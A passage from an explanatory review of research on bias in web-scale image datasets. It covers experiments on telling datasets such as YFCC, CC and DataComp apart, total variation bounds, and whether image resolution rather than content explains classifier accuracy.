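| GeoDE, guessing the country | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
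| GeoDE, naming the object | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Google Landmarks, naming the landmark | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs. The additional data made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.9) on the established tests, which they call Western-centric, but it did improve results on tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002). These tests include Dollar Street and GeoDE, which contain photographs of everyday objects from many parts of the world.

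Most of that improvement came from guessing where a photograph was taken, for which the model had ten labelled examples per place. Accuracy at naming objects and landmarks rose by only 0.1 to 1.3 points, similar to the 0.7-point gain on ImageNet. Learning enough about regional differences to tell which country a kitchen is in doesn't necessarily make a model better at recognising the stove. This model's accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes in Dollar Street also hardly changed, going from 33.0 with 10 billion pairs to 32.1 with 100 billion.

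Scores on Dollar Street's location test rose 5.5 points with the first tenfold increase in data and 5.4 with the second, much like Udandarao and colleagues' straight line. ImageNet's gains fell from 4.0 points to 0.7. One would expect this difference if ImageNet's subjects were already common enough in 10 billion pairs, while many details of ordinary life outside the West were not. The match with the straight line is only suggestive, because models trained on the larger collections saw more varied examples but no more examples in total.

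Rare languages also benefited more than common ones. The study followed seven rare languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, that together make up 0.8% of the collection. Raising each to 1% of the training examples clearly improved image and text search in those languages and made results slightly worse in common ones. Changing the mix of languages therefore brought an improvement that would otherwise have required much more data.

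Quality filters also change the mix, often in the opposite direction. The researchers used a CLIP model to select 5 billion English pairs whose text matched the image, and selected another 5 billion with a classifier trained on their own web data. They compared both sets with a random sample of English pairs of the same size. The CLIP filter gave the best results on the Western-centric tests, but both filtered sets did worse than the random sample on cultural diversity. Filtered data had been associated with smaller drops on CounterAnimal, where every animal is an ImageNet class. A filter can thus improve a dataset by ImageNet's standards while removing already scarce pictures of some places and customs.

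## Telling web datasets apart from a single image

In 2011 a simple classifier correctly identified which of twelve small datasets an image came from 39% of the time. If web-scale datasets cover more of the visual world, they should resemble each other more, and the source of an image should be harder to identify. Liu and He repeated the test with web datasets and a modern neural network, which identified the correct source for 84.7% of the images from YFCC, CC and DataComp. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

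### The experiment

To make the test difficult, Liu and He left out collections about a single subject, such as city streets or flowers. They used YFCC, CC, DataComp, WIT, LAION and ImageNet, which are large, general datasets used for pretraining. They drew a million random images from each dataset for training and 10,000 others for testing, and ignored the captions.

The main network was ConvNeXt-T, a 2022 design with 27 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about as many as a ResNet-50. It learned to sort images by dataset the same way it would learn to sort cats from dogs. Training was long, equal to 300 passes through ImageNet's usual training set. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) still reports 82.0% accuracy on the same three collections with about a quarter as much training.

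The network classified each test image separately, which is much harder than comparing whole collections. If 6% of one dataset's pictures show sunsets and 5% of another's do, the difference is easy to detect in 10,000 images from each, but it barely helps identify which dataset a single picture came from.

Liu and He also withheld each image's original dimensions from the network, an easy clue because images from different websites differ in size and shape. Before each test, they resized the image so that its shorter side was 256 pixels and cropped the central 224 by 224 pixels. However, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that resizing leaves traces of the original dimensions.

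The result hardly depends on the type of network. On YFCC, CC and DataComp (YCD), AlexNet, a network from 2012, reached 77.8% accuracy. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer all scored between 82% and 84%. A miniature ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%.

### Which datasets the network confuses

There are 20 ways to choose three datasets from six, and Liu and He trained a network on each. These are some of the results:

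| Datasets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| YFCC, CC, ImageNet (the highest) | 92.7% |
| YFCC, CC, DataComp | 84.7% |
| CC, DataComp, ImageNet | 82.8% |
| YFCC, DataComp, LAION | 72.1% |
| WIT, DataComp, LAION | 71.5% |
| ImageNet, DataComp, LAION | 68.2% |
| CC, DataComp, LAION (the lowest) | 62.8% |

The other 13 combinations fall between 83.6% and 91.9%. Only the four combinations that contain both DataComp and LAION are below 80%. Liu and He think the likely reason is that the two datasets share a source, Common Crawl, and have similar CLIP filters.

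A network that always recognised the third dataset but guessed between DataComp and LAION would get all of the third dataset's images right and half of the rest, or 66.7% overall. The four results lie within six points of that figure. With YFCC or WIT as the third dataset, the network scored higher, so it must have found some difference between DataComp and LAION. With CC it scored lower, because it also mistook some CC images for DataComp or LAION images, or the reverse.

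The results also weakly suggest that DataComp's filter for similarity to ImageNet makes the two datasets harder to tell apart. Replacing DataComp with LAION raises accuracy in all six combinations where that is possible, by an average of 1.6 points when ImageNet is one of the other datasets and 0.6 points when it isn't. These are small differences between single training runs, but they are in the expected direction.

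Accuracy generally falls as the number of datasets to choose from grows. It is 79.1% for YCD plus WIT, 67.4% when LAION is added, and 69.2% for all six datasets, where guessing would get 16.7%. The slight rise at the end is possible because ImageNet is easy to recognise and pulls up the average.

These results mostly reflect how people gathered the images. Collections from different sources are easy to tell apart, even when each has millions of varied pictures, and those from the same source with similar filters are hard. This pattern doesn't always hold, though. ImageNetV2 is a close repeat of ImageNet's test set, but a network that Liu and He trained on just 8,000 images from each told the two apart 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

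### Memorization

A large network can memorize which dataset each training image came from without finding anything that the images of one dataset have in common. Memorizing doesn't help with new images, and statisticians use this fact to check whether two samples come from the same source. They train a classifier on part of each sample and test it on the rest, as *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) explains. If the sources are identical, accuracy on the held-out part stays near chance, however well the classifier did in training.

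Liu and He's results all come from held-out images. Duplicate images within a collection could still let a model score slightly higher by memorizing, but the million DataComp images used for training are less than a thousandth of that collection, so few DataComp test images can have a copy among them.

They ran the same check on three datasets they knew to be equivalent, each a random sample from YFCC, and trained a network to identify which sample an image came from. With up to 10,000 images per sample, the network learned the training answers perfectly, but on new images it scored about 33%, which is chance. With 100,000 images per sample, it couldn't learn even the training answers, because there were too many to memorise and there was no pattern to find. Data augmentation, which alters the training images at random so that the network rarely sees the same version twice, made memorising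 harder, and training then failed even at 10,000 images per sample.

The real datasets gave the opposite result. These are accuracies on new YCD images, by the number of training images from each dataset:

| Augmentation | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 71.9% | 76.8% |
| Random cropping | 66.1% | 74.5% | 84.2% |
| Cropping and random changes such as rotation or colour | 70.2% | 78.0% | 85.0% |
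| All of these, plus blending or patching images together | 72.4% | 80.1% | 84.7% |

More images and stronger augmentation nearly always helped, as they do when a network learns to recognise objects. The miniature network can't have memorised the answers, since 7,000 parameters are too few to store them for 3 million images. The networks therefore almost certainly found real regularities that distinguish the collections. Good performance on new images doesn't show what those regularities are. They could be differences in content, such as more wedding photographs in one collection, or technical traces, such as a compression setting that one website applies to every picture.

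### Blurred, noisy and shrunken images

Liu and He took this possibility seriously. Collections might differ in how strongly their files are compressed or how finely they record colour, and a network could detect such low-level signatures where a person would notice nothing. To suppress them, Liu and He damaged all the images, for training and testing alike, and trained a new network on each damaged version of YCD. They used one kind of damage at a time, at two strengths:

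| Damage to all images | Milder | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Random colour changes | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| Blur | 80.9% | 78.1% |
| Random noise | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| Shrinking to 64 × 64 or 32 × 32 pixels | 78.4% | 68.4% |

The network was 84.7% accurate on the undamaged images and kept most of that accuracy under every treatment. Even from thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels, it identified the source about two thirds of the time. Fine traces of compression can hardly remain in a picture that small, so this is decent evidence that the network doesn't depend on those traces.

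The evidence against low-level signatures in general is weaker. Liu and He retrained the network for each treatment, so it could learn to use whatever clues that treatment left intact. Blur hides fine detail but keeps the overall colours, while colour changes do the reverse. A network that used only these two kinds of clue might do well in every row of the table without recognising any objects. Saleknia and Sabokrou similarly object that the treatments left traces of image size.

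The drops also don't measure how much the network relied on low-level signatures. Noise hides faces and lettering as well as compression marks, so the 9.6-point drop under strong noise could come from losing either.

### What the features contain

Two further experiments look for a connection between recognising datasets and recognising objects.

Liu and He froze networks pretrained without labels and trained only a linear probe on top to name each image's dataset. The networks had been pretrained with MAE, a method that hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. With a network that had learned from ImageNet and seen no YCD images, the probe was 76.2% accurate. With one that had learned from YCD images without their dataset names, it was 78.4% accurate. A network of the same design trained on the dataset names from the start reached 82.9%.

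General-purpose features therefore already contain most of the information needed to identify an image's source dataset. This is evidence against the view that networks learn these differences only when trained to classify datasets. However, MAE may be a favourable case because it is trained to reconstruct pixels, so its features probably retain details such as sharpness and texture as well as content.

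The other experiment went in the opposite direction. Liu and He froze networks that had learned to name datasets and trained a linear probe on their features to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

| Source of the frozen features | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Random parameters, no training | 6.7% |
| Naming YFCC, CC and DataComp | 27.7% |
| The same three and WIT | 34.2% |
| The same four and LAION | 34.2% |
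| All six datasets | 34.8% |
| MAE | 68.0% |
| MoCo v3 (contrastive training without labels) | 76.7% |

Learning to identify which dataset an image came from evidently teaches a network something about images in general. Adding WIT improved the features by 6.5 points. Adding LAION to a set that already contained DataComp did not improve them, which would make sense if there were few differences between the two for the network to learn.

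Liu and He conclude that the bias their networks learned is related to the content of images, and the results partly support this. A network that had only learned to detect compression marks would presumably do little better than one with random parameters at telling a goldfish from a church. But edges, textures and colours also help to recognise objects, and 34.8% is about half of what MAE achieves. The network may have learned some features that help to recognise objects while relying mainly on others to identify the dataset.

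### How well people do

Twenty volunteers, all researchers with a background in machine learning, took the YCD test. Each sorted 100 images. They had no time limit and could look through as many labelled training images as they liked while deciding.

They averaged 45.4%, with a median of 44%. Eleven scored between 40% and 45%, seven between 45% and 50%, and only two above 50%. The 14 who had done computer vision research did no better than the others, and 15 of the 20 called the task difficult. So people can detect some differences between these collections, but they either detect far fewer than the network does or use them much less effectively.

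The volunteers also said which clues they had used: people, scenery and natural light for YFCC; cartoons, products and explanatory text for CC; and white backgrounds, single products, advertisements and lettering for DataComp. Many of these tendencies are plausible, but all three collections contain pictures of people, and the volunteers listed products for both CC and DataComp. A person or a product in a single image is therefore only weak evidence of which collection it came from.

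This leaves two explanations for the gap between people and networks, and the study doesn't establish which is right. The network may use traces that people can't see, which is what Saleknia and Sabokrou suspect, given that a network with 7,000 parameters beats the average volunteer by 27 points. Or it may use many weak but visible tendencies that take a lot of practice to learn. The number of examples clearly matters. A ConvNeXt-T trained on 10,000 images per dataset without augmentation scored 43.2%, slightly below the volunteers, and no volunteer can have studied anything like 30,000 images. But augmentation raised that network's score to 72.4% with the same images, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation.

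Some of the volunteers were less surprised by the network's accuracy than Liu and He were. Before hearing the result, the volunteers, who were vision researchers, estimated how accurate a neural network would be. Of the nine who answered, six said 80%, one said 90% and two said 60%.

### What the accuracy measures

For two datasets, there is an exact relation between the best possible accuracy and how much the datasets differ. Take any set of images A, such as all pictures with a white background. Let P(A) be the share of the first dataset that belongs to A, and Q(A) the share of the second. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between these shares that any choice of A can produce:

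TV = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 when the datasets have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

A classifier in effect chooses such a set, namely the images that it assigns to the first dataset. It is right about a share P(A) of the first dataset's images and a share 1 − Q(A) of the second's. If the test contains equal numbers from both, its accuracy is

½ · P(A) + ½ · (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ · (P(A) − Q(A))

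The best classifier picks the set with the largest gap, by assigning each image to the dataset in which it is more common. Its accuracy is therefore

best accuracy = ½ + TV/2

Sen, Shanmugam and colleagues (2018), in *Mimic and Classify*, give the same result as an error rate of ½ − TV/2.

Suppose 80% of one dataset's pictures have a white background, compared with 20% of another's, and the two are otherwise alike. A classifier that uses only the background gets 80% of each dataset right, and the total variation distance (TV) between the datasets is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Making the first dataset match the second would require replacing 60% of its pictures. TV is always 0.6 when the best possible classifier is 80% accurate.

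A real network may not be the best possible classifier, so its accuracy sets only a lower bound on TV. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) gives this bound as the sum of the accuracies on the two datasets, minus 1. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Liu and He's accuracy of 81.8% implies a TV of at least 0.64, apart from a small sampling error.

The same rule gives a minimum TV for each pair of datasets in Liu and He's three-dataset tests. If the overall accuracy is a, the accuracies on the three datasets add up to 3a. None can exceed 1, so any two add up to at least 3a − 1, and the TV between those two datasets is at least 3a − 2. The 84.7% accuracy on YCD (YFCC, CC and DataComp) therefore means that each pair of those datasets has a TV of at least 0.54. Using the combination that gives the highest minimum for each pair, the minimum is 0.78 for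 YFCC and CC, only 0.16 for DataComp and LAION, and at least 0.54 for every other pair.

That last figure doesn't prove that DataComp and LAION are nearly the same, because a better classifier might separate them further. Accuracy can also fail to reveal a real difference at all. Michel and Näf built two artificial distributions that differed in only one case out of a hundred, and trained a classifier on 10,000 examples from each. With the usual cutoff, which assigns each example to the more likely source, the classifier did no better than chance. When they required an estimated probability of at least 70% to assign an example to the second source, the classifier assigned 75 examples that came from that source and 13 that didn't, which is clear evidence of a difference.

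Nearly any two collections differ a little, and with enough data some classifier will detect the difference, so the size of Liu and He's figures matters more than the fact that they exceed chance. Minimum distances of 0.5 to 0.8 are large. Liu and He conclude that dataset bias has not been relieved since 2011 and that the game has become much easier with modern networks. The distances support the claim that large differences remain, but they don't show whether the differences have grown or shrunk, because Liu and He used a far stronger classifier than the one in 2011, with a thousand times as many training images per collection, and did not run it on the old collections.

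### Which differences matter

Total variation counts every difference between datasets equally. If nothing else distinguished two datasets, an invisible compression mark on 60% of one dataset's files would add as much to the distance between them as having no animals in 60% of its pictures, though only the missing animals would be likely to harm a model.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, treat detecting a change in the data and judging its harm as separate tasks, because data changes constantly in practice, often without much effect on a model. To judge harm, they suggest taking the new examples that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, having someone label them correctly, and checking whether the model in use gets them right. If it does, the change is probably harmless.

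*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of tabular data, includes four examples of this, on subjects such as credit default and hospital readmission. In all four, several standard methods separated the new records from the old with scores of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the models' accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points, the study's threshold for harm.

The distance between two image datasets doesn't reliably predict how much their differences affect a model's accuracy either. ImageNet and ImageNetV2 are at least 0.64 apart, but Perception Encoder scored only 4.7 points lower on ImageNetV2. DataComp and LAION are the hardest pair to tell apart, but a CLIP model trained on LAION lost far more accuracy on CounterAnimal's hard backgrounds than one of the same size trained on DataComp. Finding out how the differences between web datasets affect a model requires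 training models on them, which Liu and He also did.

### Which dataset is closer to the world

The formula for TV stays the same if the two datasets change places, and it doesn't include the visual world. Suppose 20% of the pictures in one dataset have white backgrounds, and 80% in the other. A classifier would score 80% at telling them apart, whatever the share among the world's pictures. If that share were 20%, the first dataset would be accurate in this respect and the second badly skewed. If it were 80%, the reverse would be true, and if it were 50%, both would be equally wrong.

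The distances imply that some bias exists. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so two datasets' distances from the visual world must add up to at least the distance between them. If two datasets are 0.6 apart, at least one of them is 0.3 or more away from the visual world, whatever mix of images one takes that world to be. By the same argument, at least one of YFCC and CC is 0.39 or more away. Some of that distance may come from compression marks and the like, and the accuracy doesn't show which of the two is further away.

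A small distance between two datasets doesn't show that they are unbiased either. DataComp and LAION could be hard to tell apart because both represent the world well, or because they share a bias. Pictures that are rare on the web, or that CLIP matches poorly with their captions, are likely to be missing from both.

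## Which parts of an image give its dataset away

Liu and He's network identified the source of 84.7% of the images from YFCC, CC and DataComp, but that figure doesn't show which clues the network used. They also blurred the images or added noise, but each of these changes damages several kinds of clue at once. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu kept only one kind of information from every image, such as the outlines of the objects, and trained a new classifier on that alone. If the classifier beats chance on new images, the datasets must differ in that kind of information.

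### One kind of information at a time

The set-up was close to Liu and He's, apart from the shorter training. Guessing would score 33.3%.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 82.0% |
| Squares of 16 × 16 pixels in random order | 80.1% |
| High frequencies (fine detail), in grey | 79.2% |
| Images rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Object contours | 73.2% |
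| Depth maps | 73.1% |
| Edges | 71.0% |
| Low frequencies (gradual changes), in grey | 70.4% |
| Segmentation maps | 69.8% |
| Long captions written by a model | 66.1% |
| Short captions written by a model | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Shuffled pixels, same order for every image | 58.5% |
| Shuffled pixels, new order for each image | 52.2% |
| Mean colour | 48.5% |

Other pretrained models produced many of these versions. A segmentation model coloured each pixel by class, using 150 classes such as wall, building and sky. A detector drew boxes around objects and labelled each as one of 1,203 kinds. LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, wrote a sentence and a paragraph about each image, and a language model then classified the image from this text alone. The contours came from a model that outlines objects without naming them, and the edges from an older formula that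 marks sharp changes in brightness. A depth map shows the estimated distance to each point.

The captions are the best evidence that the datasets differ in content, because they contain no compression marks. They also help answer whether Liu and He's network beat people by using traces that people can't see, which Liu and He left open. Their volunteers averaged 45.4% accuracy when looking at the images, while a classifier given only the captions gets 66.1%, so much of the information that people failed to use can be put into words.

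The same result gives a rough lower bound on how much the datasets differ in content. If the overall accuracy is a, the total variation distance averaged over the three pairs of datasets is at least 2a − 1, which is 0.32 for the long captions.

Colour matters less, but it helps. When Zeng, Yin and Liu replaced each picture with its average colour, the classifier still scored 15 points above chance. It picked out YFCC's pictures easily because they are darker overall, but it often confused CC with DataComp. It scored only slightly higher on pictures with shuffled pixels, which keep all their colours but lose every shape.

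Shuffling larger pieces had almost no effect. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, the classifier came within two points of its accuracy on intact images, though a square that small may show only some leaves, part of a letter or plain white. Its accuracy therefore depends little on the overall composition of a picture. Classification using histograms of oriented gradients, which count local edge directions and predate deep learning, was 79.9% accurate.

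These results complicate what the captions suggest. The versions that come closest to 82.0% all preserve fine local detail, while those that keep mainly the objects and their layout score between 62% and 73%. Fine detail can be content, such as lettering or foliage, but it can also be a trace left by saving or resizing the file.

### Why the figures don't add up

The table doesn't divide the bias into separate shares for shape and colour, because the different versions of an image repeat much of the same information. In a photograph of a beach, for example, the segmentation map shows sky, sea and sand, the caption mentions a beach, the edges include a horizon, the depth map shows the scene receding into the distance, and the average colour is probably bluish. Each version on its own suggests an outdoor picture, and so an image from YFCC.

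Zeng, Yin and Liu tested this overlap by giving the classifier two versions of each image at once:

| Versions | First alone | Second alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels and object boxes | 52.2% | 61.5% | 68.9% |
| Shuffled pixels and contours | 52.2% | 73.1% | 74.2% |
| Object boxes and contours | 61.5% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

(The figures for boxes and contours differ slightly from those above, which are averages of three runs.)

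Accuracy was 28.2 points above chance with boxes alone and 39.8 with contours alone. These gains overlap, since adding the boxes to the contours did not raise accuracy. Colour added 7.4 points to the boxes, which show no real colours, but only 1.1 to the contours.

When a filter splits the grey version of an image into high and low frequencies, with no overlap between them, either part alone is enough to identify the dataset with at least 70% accuracy. A sharply outlined shoe on a white background, for example, leaves evidence in both parts.

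For the same reason, a drop in accuracy doesn't measure the importance of whatever the researchers removed. The autoencoder compresses an image into a sixteenth as many numbers and rebuilds it, which may remove compression marks and similar traces. Accuracy fell by only 4.6 points, and Zeng, Yin and Liu took this as a sign that low-level differences may matter less than content. But the retrained classifier could have switched to other clues, as with Liu and He's damaged images, and the autoencoder may have left some of those traces.

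Each accuracy is also only a minimum for what a better classifier could achieve. A ResNet-34, another standard network, scored 60.8% on pixels in random order, compared with ConvNeXt-T's 52.2%. Presenting the segmentation maps as 150 separate layers instead of one coloured picture lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 67.6%, though the information was the same. The few points by which contours and depth maps outscore segmentation maps are therefore weak evidence that they contain more information about the dataset. Contours also show what some objects are, since most people can recognise a bicycle from its outline.

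### Errors in the maps and captions

The captions, maps and boxes show what a model found in an image, which isn't always what the image contains. A segmentation model with 150 classes probably has no good label for a company logo or a flow chart. If it regularly labels such graphics as a wall or a signboard, the error becomes a clue to the dataset. A captioning model may also describe a small, blurry image more vaguely than a sharp one, in which case the caption still carries some information about resolution and sharpness.

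Zeng, Yin and Liu acknowledge that their results may reflect the biases of these models, especially if a model learned from data similar to one of the three datasets. They repeated the tests of boxes, contours and depth with smaller versions of the models, and accuracy changed by less than a percentage point each time. This shows that the results don't depend on having the best available detector. The repeated tests are weaker evidence that the results don't come from the models' biases, because a large and a small model from the same family may well make the same kinds of mistake.

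They also repeated Liu and He's check for memorization, using boxes and edges from random samples of YFCC. Accuracy on new images stayed at chance, so the procedure doesn't create differences where none exist.

### What the pictures show

To describe the images' content, the researchers labelled the objects in each one with models trained on three older datasets. On average, YFCC images contain the most kinds of object, followed by CC and then DataComp. Many kinds of object also appear mostly in a single dataset.

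A logistic regression classifier given only a list of the objects in each image identified the correct dataset about 52% of the time. The classifier gave each object a weight for each dataset and added up the weights. An even simpler rule, which assigns an image to whichever dataset contains its ImageNet label most often, scored 50.4%.

Traffic lights, clock towers and telephone poles pointed most strongly to YFCC. Dolls, rings, vases, blazers and websites were among the objects that pointed to CC or DataComp. The classifier trained on unaltered images was also more accurate on images containing objects concentrated in one dataset. This suggests that it uses objects too, though other features of those images could produce the same correlation.

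A classifier given only a list of the objects in an image scores well above chance, but far below 82%. The labelled boxes gave 61.9%, probably in part because they also show how many objects there are, how large they are and where they are. A list of objects records a chair the same way whether it is in a furnished room or alone on a white page.

The long captions supply some of that context. Zeng, Yin and Liu gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, 120 captions from each dataset under neutral names and asked it to place new ones. It got 52.9% right. They also had it summarise what set the three groups apart, and two other language models produced similar summaries:

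- YFCC has outdoor scenes, both natural and urban, and groups of people doing things together, such as playing sport or attending events.
- DataComp has single products, logos and other digital graphics, often on plain backgrounds and with few people.
- CC has some of both, with furnished rooms, weddings and concerts, clothing, and artistic designs.

The researchers also asked LLaVA yes-or-no questions about the images, and its answers matched the summaries. DataComp had the most product displays and white backgrounds, and YFCC had the most outdoor scenes. This is only a partial check, because LLaVA also wrote the captions that the summaries were based on.

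An older count gives more independent support for the description of YFCC. When Thomee and colleagues released the collection, they ran 1,570 concept detectors over it and found 44.3 million outdoor photographs and 14.0 million indoor ones among 99.2 million. They had set the detectors so that at least 90% of detections would be correct, which means both counts probably miss many pictures, but the three-to-one ratio of outdoor to indoor photographs is consistent with the description.

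The description of CC is less settled. Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped images from the three datasets by their visual features, without using the dataset names, and then examined the images in the group that matched their own dataset. By their count, 86% of those CC images were closest to phrases about people, clothing or indoor scenes. For DataComp, 84% were closest to phrases about products, graphics or text, and for YFCC, 86% were closest to phrases about views, vehicles or streets. These shares describe only the most typical images, and the researchers chose the phrases after looking at the pictures. Still, their results associate people with CC, whereas Zeng, Yin and Liu associate people more with YFCC. Both collections evidently contain many people, but those in CC are more often indoors or modelling clothes.

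### How collection choices shaped the content

Zeng, Yin and Liu trace these differences to how the three datasets were built. The clearest case is YFCC, which comes entirely from Flickr, where people post images of their travels, landscapes and social events. Its builders also left out uploads marked as screenshots, which removed one source of digital graphics.

The collection's preference for outdoor scenes must come mostly from Flickr itself. Thomee and colleagues included as many photographs with a recorded location as possible, and took only pictures under Creative Commons licences, which seem to attract people with more serious cameras. These choices could also have tilted the collection outdoors, but it closely matches Flickr as a whole. The largest difference they found in any subject, camera, date or country was 3.5 percentage points.

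CC and DataComp come from web pages in general, which contain many advertisements, shop pictures and infographics. The two datasets still differ, and the rules for CC's captions may be one reason. Changpinyo and colleagues discarded any text without a noun and a determiner (a word such as "a" or "the"), and kept only pairs whose text shared a term with the labels an image-recognition service gave the picture. "A bride in a garden" could pass, but a bare product name and model number would not. They also replaced people's names with a placeholder to protect privacy. This changed about a quarter of the captions, so the rules evidently let through many pictures connected with named people.

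DataComp's two filters probably pushed it towards products and graphics. CLIP can read much of the writing in pictures, so a book cover whose alt-text gives the title is likely to get a high CLIP score, while a family photograph captioned "Summer 2009" is not. The other filter selects images similar to ImageNet's, which mostly show one main object, and Zeng, Yin and Liu suggest that this is why DataComp has so few kinds of object per image. ImageNet also has hardly any classes for people, which may help explain why DataComp shows fewer people.

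Gadre and colleagues report that their best filter raised a CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet by 6.9 points over the unfiltered pool. This account of how the filters changed DataComp's content is plausible but untested. Common Crawl contains many shop pictures of one item on a white background, so the object counts might have been low before any filtering. Counting objects in the pool before and after each filter would distinguish the two explanations, but Zeng, Yin and Liu only compared the finished datasets. LAION would also be a useful comparison, because it lacks the filter for similarity to ImageNet.

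Some collection choices leave marks on images that are unrelated to their subject matter. Gadre and colleagues blurred the faces in DataComp's image pool to protect privacy. A blurred face could therefore identify an image as DataComp's, even if all three datasets contained the same mix of people, products and landscapes.

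## Whether image size explains the result

Image size may be the strongest clue to an image's dataset that is unrelated to its subject. Saleknia and Sabokrou argued in April 2026 that dataset classifiers rely mostly on traces of an image's original resolution, meaning its height and width in pixels before resizing. If they are right, the 84.7% accuracy on YFCC, CC and DataComp mainly reflects differences in the images' original sizes, not in their content.

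Saleknia and Sabokrou became suspicious because a network with only 7,000 parameters had beaten Liu and He's volunteers, and a network that small can hardly understand pictures better than people do. They measured the average of height and width for each image and found clearly different distributions across the datasets. Most images around 100 pixels come from DataComp, and CC images are the most common at around 640 pixels. YFCC's sizes cluster tightly. CC's builders had kept only images over 400 pixels, so a network that can tell that an image was originally small can rule out CC.

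### How resizing leaves a trace

A network needs all its images at one size, here 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 in total. An original of 100 by 100 pixels has only 10,000, so the software has to create most of the final pixels by blending neighbouring ones (interpolation), which leaves the image soft and without really fine detail. An original of 2,240 by 2,240 pixels is shrunk instead, and each final pixel can average a block of 100 original ones, which gives crisp edges and removes most of the camera's noise.

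Resizing also changes compression marks. JPEG stores images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and faint borders between the blocks remain in many files. Enlarging the small original stretches its blocks to about 18 pixels across, while shrinking the large one reduces its blocks to less than a pixel. Two images resized to the same dimensions can therefore still contain a resolution artifact, a trace of their original size.

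### Textures, smaller copies and residues

Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs on YCD. They used 10,000 training images per collection, where Liu and He had used up to a million, and started from networks already trained on ImageNet. They then ran three experiments:

- They made 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels and 1,000 of 640 by 640, and gave them to the networks trained on real images.
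- They shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged it again to 224 by 224 (two-step resizing).
- They resized each image to 224 by 224, then back to its original size, and subtracted the original. They trained new networks on these differences, or residues, alone.

| Network | Ordinary images | Two-step resizing | Residues | 100-pixel textures labelled DataComp | 640-pixel textures labelled CC |
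|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.2% | 70.9% | 88.5% | 80.8% | 51.0% |
| EfficientViT | 85.0% | 71.6% | 88.9% | 83.1% | 57.1% |
| MViTv2 | 86.5% | 68.4% | 89.4% | 74.6% | 49.3% |

The textures are the best evidence that the networks respond to size. They contain no objects at either size, yet the networks labelled 75–83% of them DataComp at 100 pixels and only 23–26% at 640. But because a texture gives a network no other cues, the test can't show how much size matters when a picture also contains recognizable objects or scenes.

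Two-step resizing lowered the networks' accuracy by 13 to 18 points. Some of that loss probably comes from weaker resolution artifacts, but the resizing also discards three quarters of the pixels, which removes details such as small lettering and distant faces. Liu and He shrank their images further, to 64 by 64 pixels, and still got 78.4%, a drop of only 6.3 points. Much of the larger drop may therefore come from the small training sets, or from starting with networks trained on sharper images.

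Liu and He's accuracy of 78.4% at 64 pixels also counts against the size explanation. At that resolution, an original of 100 pixels has to be shrunk, just as one of 2,000 pixels does, so the softness that comes from enlargement should mostly disappear. Some traces of the original size could survive, such as the jagged edges left when software skips pixels instead of averaging them, but it would be surprising if these were enough to produce that accuracy by themselves. Liu and He also shrank any image with a shorter side over 500 pixels until that side was 500 pixels before training. This hardly affected accuracy, so the classifier evidently doesn't depend on distinguishing large originals from very large ones.

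The residues gave the highest accuracy but are the weakest support for the argument. Subtracting a resized copy from a large photograph leaves the detail lost at the smaller size, such as hair, leaves, print and the exact position of edges, and much of that is content. Resizing a 100-pixel original to 224 pixels and back loses very little, so its residue is nearly blank, which reveals the image's size. In both cases the residue contains information that an ordinary classifier never receives, because it only sees the 224-pixel version. A score of 88–89% shows that the lost detail can identify a dataset, but not that the original networks used it.

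Saleknia and Sabokrou's other evidence is a correlation. Most of the images their networks misclassified had sizes at which the collections overlap. The networks also did worst on DataComp and LAION, whose size distributions are very similar. A network that classified images by size would show this pattern, but similar content could also explain it. DataComp and LAION share a source and a kind of filter, so their contents should be similar too, and small product photographs resemble one another in more than size.

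They also offer a new explanation for why accuracy rises with more training images, which Liu and He had taken as a sign that the network learns general patterns. In this explanation, more images give the network a better estimate of each collection's image sizes. Their own plots make this doubtful, because 2,000 CC images already reproduce the collection's size distribution almost perfectly. Yet accuracy in Liu and He's experiments kept rising, from 72.4% with 10,000 images per collection to 84.7% with a million. A network may need more examples to learn to infer size from pixels than to learn which sizes are common, but the plots don't show that.

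### Content and nuisance

Behind the experiments is a simple model of what a classifier uses. Saleknia and Sabokrou treat each image as a pair (S, N), where S is its content (objects, scenes, actions and composition) and N is nuisance, such as resolution, compression and colour statistics. Let pᵢ(s, n) be the probability that an image from dataset i has content s and nuisance n. The best possible classifier uses both and picks the dataset for which

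pᵢ(s, n)

is largest. To measure content alone, one would instead pick the dataset with the largest

pᵢ(s) = ∫ pᵢ(s, n) dn

which adds up the probabilities of that content over every possible size, compression setting and so on. For a picture of a shoe, the first rule asks which dataset has the most shoe pictures of this size and sharpness, and the second asks only which has the most shoe pictures.

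A classifier that makes the best use of both image size and content must be at least as accurate as one that makes the best use of content alone. If the classifier is good enough, its accuracy on whole images is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy possible from content alone, but not a lower limit. This is a sound objection to reading 84.7% as a measure of how well content distinguishes the datasets.

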